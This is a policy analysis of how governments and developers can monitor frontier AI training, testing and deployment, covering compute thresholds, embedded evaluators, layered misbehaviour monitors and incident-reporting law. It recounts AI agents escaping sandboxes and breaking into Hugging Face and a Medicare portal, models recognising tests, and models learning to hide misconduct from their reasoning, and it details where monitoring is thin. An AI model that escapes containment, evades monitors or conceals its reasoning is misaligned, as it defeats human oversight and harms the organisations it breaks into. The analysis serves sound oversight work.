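A reassuring statement delays a government only if officials were ready to act without it and held back because they believed it. That did not happen in the Medicare case before 10 September, because OpenAI had told the Australian government nothing about the breach. This silence caused 83 of the 97 days of delay, and the rest came from an unwatched inbox, checks on the claim and slow communication inside the government. In its email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patients' records. That reassurance may have made the matter seem less urgent, but the agency's staff still investigated it.

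British ministers had a testing body that was warning them, so competing priorities and the lack of an event that affected people at home explain Burnham's late reaction better than reassurance does. In the United States, Trump gave more reassurance than he received. He cited competition with China and his dislike of regulation, and he would probably have opposed binding rules even if every developer had predicted disaster. Amodei and others came close to predicting it, and he did not change his position.

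The White House accord is more likely to have caused some delay, because officials and companies can point to it as something they have done. Trump presented the Super Intelligence Force as the next step after the accord, and the force's 120 days began a new waiting period, as often happens after a promise. But Congress had not passed a frontier AI law before the accord either, and the president's veto was already the main obstacle. If members who supported a bill in September drop it in 2027 and cite the accord as a reason, that would be much better evidence that the accord caused delay.

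Developers' ratings may have had more influence, because most governments cannot test frontier models themselves and have little other evidence. This is a guess, since no minister has publicly said that a rating persuaded them to wait. It is hard to check, because officials who rely on a rating and wait have no decision to explain.

Albanese and Trump had similar information but different amounts to lose from restricting AI. Both knew by late September that AI agents had broken into real systems, and the same companies had told both governments they wanted mandatory rules. Australia has no leading developer, so its government could regulate the industry with little fear of losing a national lead, while Trump thought the US lead was at stake.

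## Monitoring the training of frontier models

The Australian government learned that an agent had entered its Medicare portal only after OpenAI had trained the model, put it into use and searched its own records. To get earlier warning, a government has to monitor a model while the developer is still building it. It could use records of chips and data centres, notice of large training runs, tests during training, inspectors inside the company, and tests before release. The earliest of these measures reveal the least about what a model will be able to do.

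### Chips and data centres

A developer needs a building, a large electricity supply and tens of thousands of chips before it can train a frontier model. Chip makers know whom they sell to, cloud companies know who rents their machines, and grid operators know who has asked for a large connection. Outsiders can also estimate a site's power from planning permits and satellite images. A large data centre usually takes a year or more to build, so these records could give enough warning even for a response that takes 12 months.

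Records of chip sales and data centres show only that a company could train a large model. A company can use the same data centre to train a new model or to run an old one for customers. Chips drop out of the records when a buyer quietly resells them, and the records don't cover improvements in training methods. Officials would do better to use the records to decide which companies to question, because nearly all their alarms would be false if they treated every new data centre as a danger.

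### Notice of a large training run

The simplest way for a government to find out about a training run is to make the developer report it. Biden's executive order 14110 of October 2023 required this for runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Companies had to report what they were training or planned to train, how they protected the model from theft, and how it performed in safety tests. They also had to report any data centre able to perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, a speed that required roughly 100,000 of the best chips then on sale. At 40% of full speed, such a site would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 29 days.

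| Law | Threshold | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | October 2023 until revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks | Since August 2025 |
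| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with the fullest duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, and a report when releasing a model | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same two figures, after amendment | Similar to California's | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's law | Aimed at the same large developers | Annual independent audits | Audits from 2028 |

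Under the European law, a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", though its developer can try to persuade the Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of knowing that it will. A company with 100,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, passes 10<sup>25</sup> on the third day. If it waited until then and used the full two weeks, the Commission would be notified on day 17 of a run that might last a hundred days. A company that plans such a run knows beforehand that it will pass the threshold, so it should give notice before it starts.

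California's law counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold, but it does not require developers to announce a training run. EU officials may therefore learn of a run in San Francisco before California officials do. The European duties apply to models that developers put on the European market, and may not cover models that developers keep for their own use.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens

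By Barnett's lowest estimate, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations when Biden signed his order would have needed only about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> three years later, below even the European threshold. The leading developers would still exceed the threshold because they spend more on each new model, but it would miss companies that reach the same capability two or three years later with less computation.

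Developers can also get more from a finished model by using more computing power to let it work longer on each problem, have it try many answers and keep the best, or run many copies together. None of this counts towards a training threshold. OpenAI had about 1,200 agents running in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, but training the model would have taken the same number of operations if only one agent had been running.

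Lowering the threshold every year would catch the cheaper models, but also more and more small companies and harmless models. These false alarms are tolerable if passing the threshold means only that a developer has to fill in a form and answer questions, but passing it would be a poor reason to stop a training run.

### Measuring a model while it trains

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed tracking how well a model predicts text instead of how much computing went into it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) recommends log-perplexity, which a developer can measure throughout pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one). The developer takes text the model has never seen, notes the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averages the logarithms of these probabilities and drops the minus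 sign. A lower score means better predictions. Assuming natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e<sup>−0.99</sup>, or 37%.

OpenAI published its own scores. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that they were measured on a fixed sample of the company's code. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that OpenAI saw appear as the score fell.

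| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | About 50% | Not yet known |

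Pachocki expects more new abilities in the last range but does not know what they will be, and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also concedes that nobody could have predicted the earlier ones from the score. A government could therefore use log-perplexity as a warning that new abilities are about to appear, but it would need other tests to find out what they are.

*OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, from PYMNTS, reports technical objections from rivals. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief said that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Companies train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. An inspector could remove part of that problem by scoring every model on the same secret text, per character instead of per token. The score would still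 miss whatever a developer adds after pretraining. But a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought the score was a much better measure than compute alone, because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits tied to the score, but has not proposed a first limit or a date.

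Developers can also run capability evaluations on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. These evaluations give more specific evidence weeks or months before release, but usually only the developer sees the results.

### Inspectors inside the company

An outside auditor based at the company could also see those results. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the US government regularly interview AI companies' employees and place auditors in the companies, as it places resident inspectors in nuclear power stations. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company lets a new model automate its research and loses control of the model. Some employees see the danger but do not know whom to tell.

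In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised a private version of this, in which they would admit evaluators with access like an employee's. Anthropic first named Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as an evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access and would publish its results.

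OpenAI has kept its promise only in part. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns from rewards.
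- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developer intends.
- Goodfire studies what happens inside models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) describes Apollo's terms. Its team can examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, and speak only to employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, an AI safety group, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages (Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such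 work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot but judged that it fell short of what Altman had pledged, which seems right.

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "part of the training of one model". Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, which covered the company's largest training run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more (Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026)). The two accounts are partly compatible, because even the largest reinforcement learning run is only part of one model's training. Neither man identified a request that OpenAI had refused. EconoTimes' *Apollo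 Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Nightingale's view that Apollo may be unable to reach a definite finding.

American scientists had a similar problem at Dimona, where they could inspect the reactor but never saw the plant beneath it. Apollo has an advantage over them because OpenAI has agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If Apollo reports that it could not answer a question, readers will at least know not to take the absence of a warning as reassurance.

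### Tests before release

Developers, UK AISI and its American counterpart test many models shortly before release. These tests can show directly whether a model can, for example, break into a network, but they come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about the developer's own precautions, such as whether it monitors every internal use of the model.

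Outside testers also need permission to test models. Britain has no leading developer, and UK AISI gets models under voluntary agreements. In September 2026 the institute published a letter saying that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. On 12 October Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine treats the earlier American block as fact, while The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

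The interruption probably did little damage, since cyber capability grows by only about 15% in a month if it doubles every five months. The bigger problem is that another government could stop the tests again, perhaps just when a model alarms it. Narayan acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about whether access will last.

### Where capability tests now fail

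METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results on tasks of different lengths. This works well when the model fails many of the tasks. In May 2026 METR said that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it reported only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the 20 longest tasks in a test each take 16 hours, and the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. A model that completes 16 of the 20 has odds of 4 to 1, so its estimated horizon is 4 × 16, or 64 hours. If it completes two more by luck, the odds rise to 9 to 1 and the estimate rises to 144 hours, even though the model hasn't been tested on any task longer than 16 hours.

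In June METR published three different values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not regard them as robust. A government that had tied an action to a particular time horizon would have had to decide which value to believe. METR could add longer tasks, but people must first complete them to learn how long they take, and models may improve faster than METR can collect such tasks.

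A good result is also weaker evidence of safety when models can recognise tests. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and it has a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and passes every safe one. If the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous falls to about 8%. But if half of all dangerous models would recognise the test and behave well, the probability falls only to about 20%.

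Tests can also understate how well a model behaves in real use. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports an OpenAI study in which models that paid more attention to how they were being judged obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. OpenAI recommends making tests more realistic and combining them with observation of real use and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Pachocki nevertheless expects current methods of auditing a model's behaviour to become less reliable.

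### Objections to closer monitoring

Monitoring is cheap compared with training. Apollo's team of six worked for four months, or two person-years, while a frontier training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Deciding who should pay is harder. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from researchers, asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that condition, although it is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's money. A levy on the largest developers, paid out to evaluators by a public body, would weaken the financial tie between evaluators and the companies they assess.

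Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may also soften their findings. METR and Redwood stood by their report on the Hugging Face attack, but admitted that fear of deterring companies from inviting outside evaluators had influenced how they wrote and redacted it (Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). Employees may become more cautious about talking to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. A legal right of access would help with both problems, because a company could not withdraw it after a critical report.

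Companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets, since an evaluator could pass what it learns to a competitor. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Details of how a company trained a model may be both valuable to rivals and necessary for judging the model's risks. Government inspectors could read such details in confidence and publish only their conclusions, but the public would then have to trust the inspectors, and the details could be stolen from the government as well as from the company.

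Some critics worry more about the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would hold power over it. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules and use them to keep competitors out. The high thresholds in American state laws partly address this second concern by exempting small developers, but they would exempt fewer if governments lowered them to keep up with better methods.

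His first complaint applies much more to a power to stop training than to a power to inspect it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants both powers. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei's proposals include compulsory risk assessments before training, embedded evaluators, and audits that could block a model's deployment. A legislature could grant powers for the assessments and evaluators without the audits. It could also place inspectors and the officials who act on their findings in separate bodies, and let developers appeal to a court. Even a power only to inspect can be abused, since an official who learns first what the most capable models can do may use that knowledge for political or military advantage.

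## Monitoring deployed and internally used models

Tests before release can only sample what a model might do, so developers can learn more by monitoring it once employees or customers start using it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that none of the company's existing tests had caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI could respond directly because it saw the failures itself, but a government learns of such problems only if somebody tells it.

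### From an odd action to a minister's desk

Suppose an agent does something nobody asked it to do. Software raises an alert, an employee reviews it, and the company decides whether to stop the agent. The company may then notify a government and anyone the agent harmed, and somebody eventually publishes the story. No single public case has a reliable time for every step, but OpenAI's 2026 incidents together provide a time for each.

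| Step | Time | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Action to automatic alert | Up to 15 minutes | Escape during a training run, September |
| Alert to human review | 3 minutes | The same escape |
| Alert to containment | 23 days | Alert of 27 June, before the Hugging Face attack |
| Company's discovery to notice to the agency affected | 29 days | Medicare portal |
| Notice to the prime minister's office | 9 days | Medicare portal |
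| Prime minister's office to publication | 5 days | Medicare portal |

The software and the first reviewer took 18 minutes at most, while the later steps took 66 days in total. Detection was usually worse than the table suggests. Nobody noticed the Medicare break-in for 54 days, and the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic initially failed to notice when their models tried to break out.

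The longest delay inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack came after people had seen the evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted on-call staff to suspicious activity, but they decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attack peaked two weeks later. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). After another internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents the next day.

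The staff on call in June had traced the alert to agents leaving one another messages on an improvised board, which may have looked odd rather than dangerous. But a pause costs far less than a break-in at another company. If an unnecessary pause would cost $100,000 and an attack would cause $10 million in damage, they should have paused if they thought the chance of an attack was above 1%.

In June, an OpenAI reviewer who was unsure could let the evaluation continue. Under rules OpenAI described in August, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI expects the monitoring to increase the computing power needed to run the monitored models by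 about 20%.

### How OpenAI watches its agents

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes four layers of automatic monitoring followed by a human response:

- *Activation probes* are small programs that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, so they raise many false alarms.
- *A reviewer model* reads the agent's recent conversation, its written reasoning and its use of tools.
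- *An investigative agent* goes through the agent's full history and can run code to check what happened.
- *An automated investigation*, used for sensitive work, compares that history with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

Several layers of monitoring reduce false alarms. Suppose agents complete a million harmless tasks a day. If one monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, staff will face 10,000 false alarms. If three independent monitors run in sequence and each flags 1% of the harmless tasks that reach it, staff will face one false alarm. But if each layer also catches only 90% of the dangerous tasks that reach it, just 73% of those tasks will get through all three and reach a person. Real layers are also not independent, because misleading reasoning that fools one model may well fool another.

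OpenAI checks for misses by sending the reviewer model a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. If the probes had missed ten dangerous tasks, the sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that activity from the most advanced training runs and from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. The reviewer checks this activity when the agent finishes a turn or summarises its earlier work. An agent can do a lot in one long turn, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

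OpenAI replayed the records of the July Hugging Face incident through the new system to see whether it would have helped. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI believes its staff could have stopped the agents well before they reached any outside service.

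These are OpenAI's own figures, and no outsider has published a check of them. Detection is also easier in a replay than in live use. OpenAI built the system after studying the incident, so it knew what to look for, and recorded agents cannot adapt to being watched. A replay doesn't test how people respond to an alert, and the evaluation continued after OpenAI had an alert on 27 June.

The September case is better evidence because it happened in live use. During training, a model found a way onto the internet through a fault in the system computers use to look up web addresses. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning for 11 days. The monitors may have greatly limited what the model could do on the internet, though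 they did not keep it off. A single success doesn't show how many escapes went unnoticed, and OpenAI has published no detection rates.

### Where the monitoring is thin

The Hugging Face incident began in evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. Four months earlier, OpenAI had reported reassuring results from monitoring its employees' use of agents. About 1,000 conversations had set off moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests, and none had set off the most serious kind (IT Brief Australia). These results were some evidence about the monitored conversations, but not about unmonitored evaluations.

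OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, reports that the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, which is much wider coverage than before. But staff don't see every alert promptly. Diario TI reports that false alarms are too common for OpenAI to page staff at night about everything. Only alerts about frontier training can page someone at any hour. Alerts about most other work reach staff only in office hours, and OpenAI has switched off paging for internal Codex use. Such an alert raised at 6 pm on a Friday would wait 63 hours, until 9 am on Monday, which is about twice the 30 hours' warning in the replay. The attack on Hugging Face peaked from a Saturday to a Monday. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would automatically pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

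Monitoring can also teach a model to hide misconduct. If a developer lowers the model's reward whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to continue the misconduct but leave it out of its reasoning. OpenAI says it has seen this happen, so it leaves the reward unchanged when a training sample sets off the monitors, though this gives up a chance to discourage the behaviour directly. It also says that advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals, so the second and third layers may become less reliable.

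Developers can also track how their computing power is used, a check that does not depend on a model's reasoning. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers be able to detect internal agents misusing large amounts of computing power, for example to start an unauthorised training run. To hide such a run, an agent would have to falsify the records of thousands of chips as well as leave the plan out of its reasoning. This check would not catch a small theft of computing power, and the Medicare break-in would have needed very little.

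OpenAI monitors outside customers less closely. For models above its "Critical" cyber threshold, software can pause a conversation and alert a business customer, but it does not routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff. It covers only one of the two main interfaces through which other companies' programs use the models. Because OpenAI has promised some customers not to keep their data, the software may also have a record of only part of what an agent did. These limits protect privacy, and few hospitals or law firms would want OpenAI's employees reading their work. METR and Redwood tested an earlier version of the internal system and found several flaws that let them get around it, most of which OpenAI says it has fixed.

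### What developers must report

A developer that finds a serious problem may have to report it to a government. The rules differ most in what counts as an incident and in whether they cover models used only by their developer.

| Rule | What to report | To whom | By when | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer and so raises catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes. Large developers also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months |
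| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Apparently, since its definitions follow California's |
| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Doubtful if the model never reaches the European market |
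| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | The same | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other harm | Doubtful for the same reason |
| Planned British amendments | Serious incidents and near misses | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

New York's law, the European code and California's law would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare break-in, because New York's law was not yet in force, nobody was hurt, and the agent was running inside the company. The Next Web similarly notes that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August and told the Australian agency on 10 September. If the three deadlines had applied from 12 August, the report would have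 been due on 15 August under New York's law, 17 August under the European code and 27 August under California's.

A short deadline forces a company to report before it knows all the facts. To allow for this, the European code calls for a brief first report, updates every four weeks while the incident remains open, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Kwon explained that OpenAI waited because it wanted to understand more. Under a similar rule, it could have filed a brief report and updated it as it learned more. Officials would have to accept that some first reports will be wrong.

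All these deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to suspect it, so none would have shortened the 54 days during which nobody noticed. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting will achieve little unless developers can also see what their agents are doing in real time. A law that sets a reporting deadline without requiring monitoring gives companies a reason to monitor less, because a company that doesn't look for incidents has none to report.

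Under the American and European rules in the table, reports also go to governments, not to the organisation an agent has broken into. Clymer and colleagues want developers to tell their home governments rapidly about potentially catastrophic risks, including those they observe in agents used only internally. When they wrote, in April 2025, the American and British institutes had no way to track such agents. Their proposal would fill a serious gap, but the Medicare report would have gone to the American government, and the Australian government would have learned of it only if American officials had passed it on.

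### What counts as a near miss

Britain plans to add its reporting duty to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but ministers have not yet defined a near miss. Counting every moderate alert could bring the regulator a thousand unimportant reports from one developer, but if only injuries counted, it would have received no reports about the events of summer 2026.

American agencies published a usable definition on 16 October. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. They concern what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine limits its operator has set. An agent that leaves its sandbox meets this definition even if it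 does no damage. An agent that follows a criminal's instructions does not. The Vanguard USA groups the ten practices into five stages:

- *Preparation:* give agents access only to what they need, let them reach only approved network addresses, and have people and other models try to defeat the controls. Senior managers should accept the risk before a run starts or resumes.
- *Detection:* define what each agent may do, and plant decoys that reveal when one has gone further.
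- *Response:* have a shutdown policy, including for when the monitoring itself fails or something tampers with it, and preserve the evidence.
- *Recovery:* confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown controls work before restarting the agents.
- *Reporting:* meet any legal duties, share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

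According to ExecutiveGov, the practices grew out of established methods for handling computer break-ins and carry out a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. *AI Incident Response* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May, describes the plan as asking for both written standards and technical tools, such as "fly-away kits" for response teams. The guidance came 15 months after the recommendation, and in that time OpenAI's models escaped and broke into other organisations.

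Following these practices would probably have prevented much of the summer's trouble, since a firm policy would have led to a shutdown after the June alert. But a company can ignore them without penalty. Reporting near misses is voluntary and has no deadline, so a developer can wait until it has fixed the problem or released its next model. Whoever reports most honestly will appear to have the worst record. If five developers each have four near misses in a quarter and only two report them, NIST will hear of eight out of twenty. If a third developer then begins to report, the total will rise to twelve even though nothing has become more dangerous.

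A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. The bill would help most if it covered near misses, because incidents that do visible damage are the most likely to become public anyway.

### Finders, coordinators and defenders

A policy memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, proposes a way to keep warnings from failing to reach the right people, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal did. The memo divides the work among three roles. Finders, such as developers, outside testers and academics, discover a dangerous capability or incident. A coordinator, preferably a government office with expert staff, checks the report and judges how urgent it is. Defenders, such as cyber agencies, health authorities or the owners of a vulnerable system, receive what they need to protect themselves.

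The idea comes from software security, where researchers who find a flaw often report it through a coordinating body so that the maker can fix it before criminals learn of it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was the finder and Services Australia the defender, but they had no coordinator that knew whom to contact. A coordinator would be even more useful when the warning concerns a capability. If a tester finds that a new model can attack the software that runs water plants, a coordinator can alert hundreds of plants at once without telling them how the attack works.

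A coordinator can also delay warnings if it checks every report thoroughly before passing it on. It should therefore forward an urgent warning while it is still checking, and say how confident it is. Its files would describe unrepaired weaknesses in many important systems, which would make them worth stealing. An office that also works for an intelligence agency might be tempted to keep a useful weakness secret, so the NSA's role in receiving American reports deserves some scrutiny.

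### Employees who speak up

If a company decides not to report, its employees may be the only other people who know. California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to any employee who reports through it. The protection covers staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who saw the June alert would rely on more general employment law. Even a safety specialist might have struggled to show that messages on an improvised board posed a specific and substantial danger.

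In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and went public. He complained mainly about the industry's culture and the carelessness of its companies, as Mowshowitz recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. His public resignation was a costly signal because he gave up a well-paid job. But an official can do much less with a general complaint than with the date of an ignored alert, and someone who has left the company cannot report the next ignored alert.

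Employees can also be wrong or have a grudge, which is a good reason to let them report confidentially to a coordinator that can check their claims quietly. A false alarm then does the company little harm, whereas it can do real harm if employees' only outlet is a newspaper.

### What one company cannot see

A single developer will usually have too few incidents to tell a trend from bad luck. Suppose each of six developers averages one serious escape every six months. A developer that has two or more in six months learns little, because that would happen by chance about 26% of the time. If the six pool their reports, they should expect six escapes in that period and would see twelve or more by chance only about 2% of the time, so twelve would be strong evidence that the rate had risen. This assumes that the escapes are independent. If several developers adopt the same flawed training method,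 their numbers will rise together, and only someone who sees all the reports can look for the common cause.

In June 2026, a shared system could have warned others only about what OpenAI had noticed, but such a warning might have led Anthropic to find its own models' break-ins sooner.

Public databases are a poor substitute. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects press reports and labels them automatically. OECD's *OpenAI Bots Escape and Attempt Cyber Attack, Prompting Safety Warnings* (2026) summarises an article about the 700 agents, then classes it as a possible future hazard because it reports no actual harm. That label applies only to the one article, which dealt mainly with future risks. But incident counts based on such labels would miss real incidents, and would also depend on what journalists chose to write about.

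Aviation has a better system for sharing warnings. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misread an ambiguous chart and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, partly in response. It has since received more than two million confidential reports and now gets about 100,000 a year. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA also waives the penalty for most unintentional violations reported within ten days, unless they involved an accident or a crime.

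A reporting system for frontier AI could copy aviation's separation between regulator and collector, and its protection for prompt reports. Anonymity would be harder to preserve, because there are many thousands of pilots but perhaps six companies that could report on a very capable model, and rivals would guess which one had sent the report. An AI developer would also be reporting on a product it wants to sell, whereas pilots report their own mistakes. Even in aviation, voluntary reports cannot be used to measure how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many pilots stay silent.

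Pooling also does not guarantee that anyone will act. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had come within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other there. In 85 of these, about two a month, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the data all along but had not moved the helicopter route.

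## Watching a rival state's AI programme

A government can order its own developers to report incidents or admit inspectors, but it has no such power over developers in a rival country. It has to judge foreign AI by what companies there build, buy and publish, and by what its spies can learn.

### What a foreign government can see

| What it can observe | What this suggests | What remains unknown |
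|---|---|---|
| Data centres and their power use | How much computing the country could do | Whether a site is training a new model or serving customers |
| Chip purchases | How fast that capacity is growing | Smuggled chips, home-made chips and chips rented abroad |
| Scientific publications | Which methods researchers are trying | Methods that a company keeps to itself |
| Released models | What the developer could do some months earlier | What it now uses internally |
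| Recruitment | What a company or ministry is working on | Whether the work is succeeding |
| Stolen documents and informants | Potentially all of the above | Whether the source is honest and up to date |

Photographs from a single flight over Cuba revealed Soviet missiles because missiles have a recognisable shape. A data centre looks the same from above whether it is answering customers' questions or running ten thousand agents that do AI research. A better training method may consist of a few hundred lines of code, which satellites cannot photograph. In this respect AI is more like Dimona, where the most important plant was underground.

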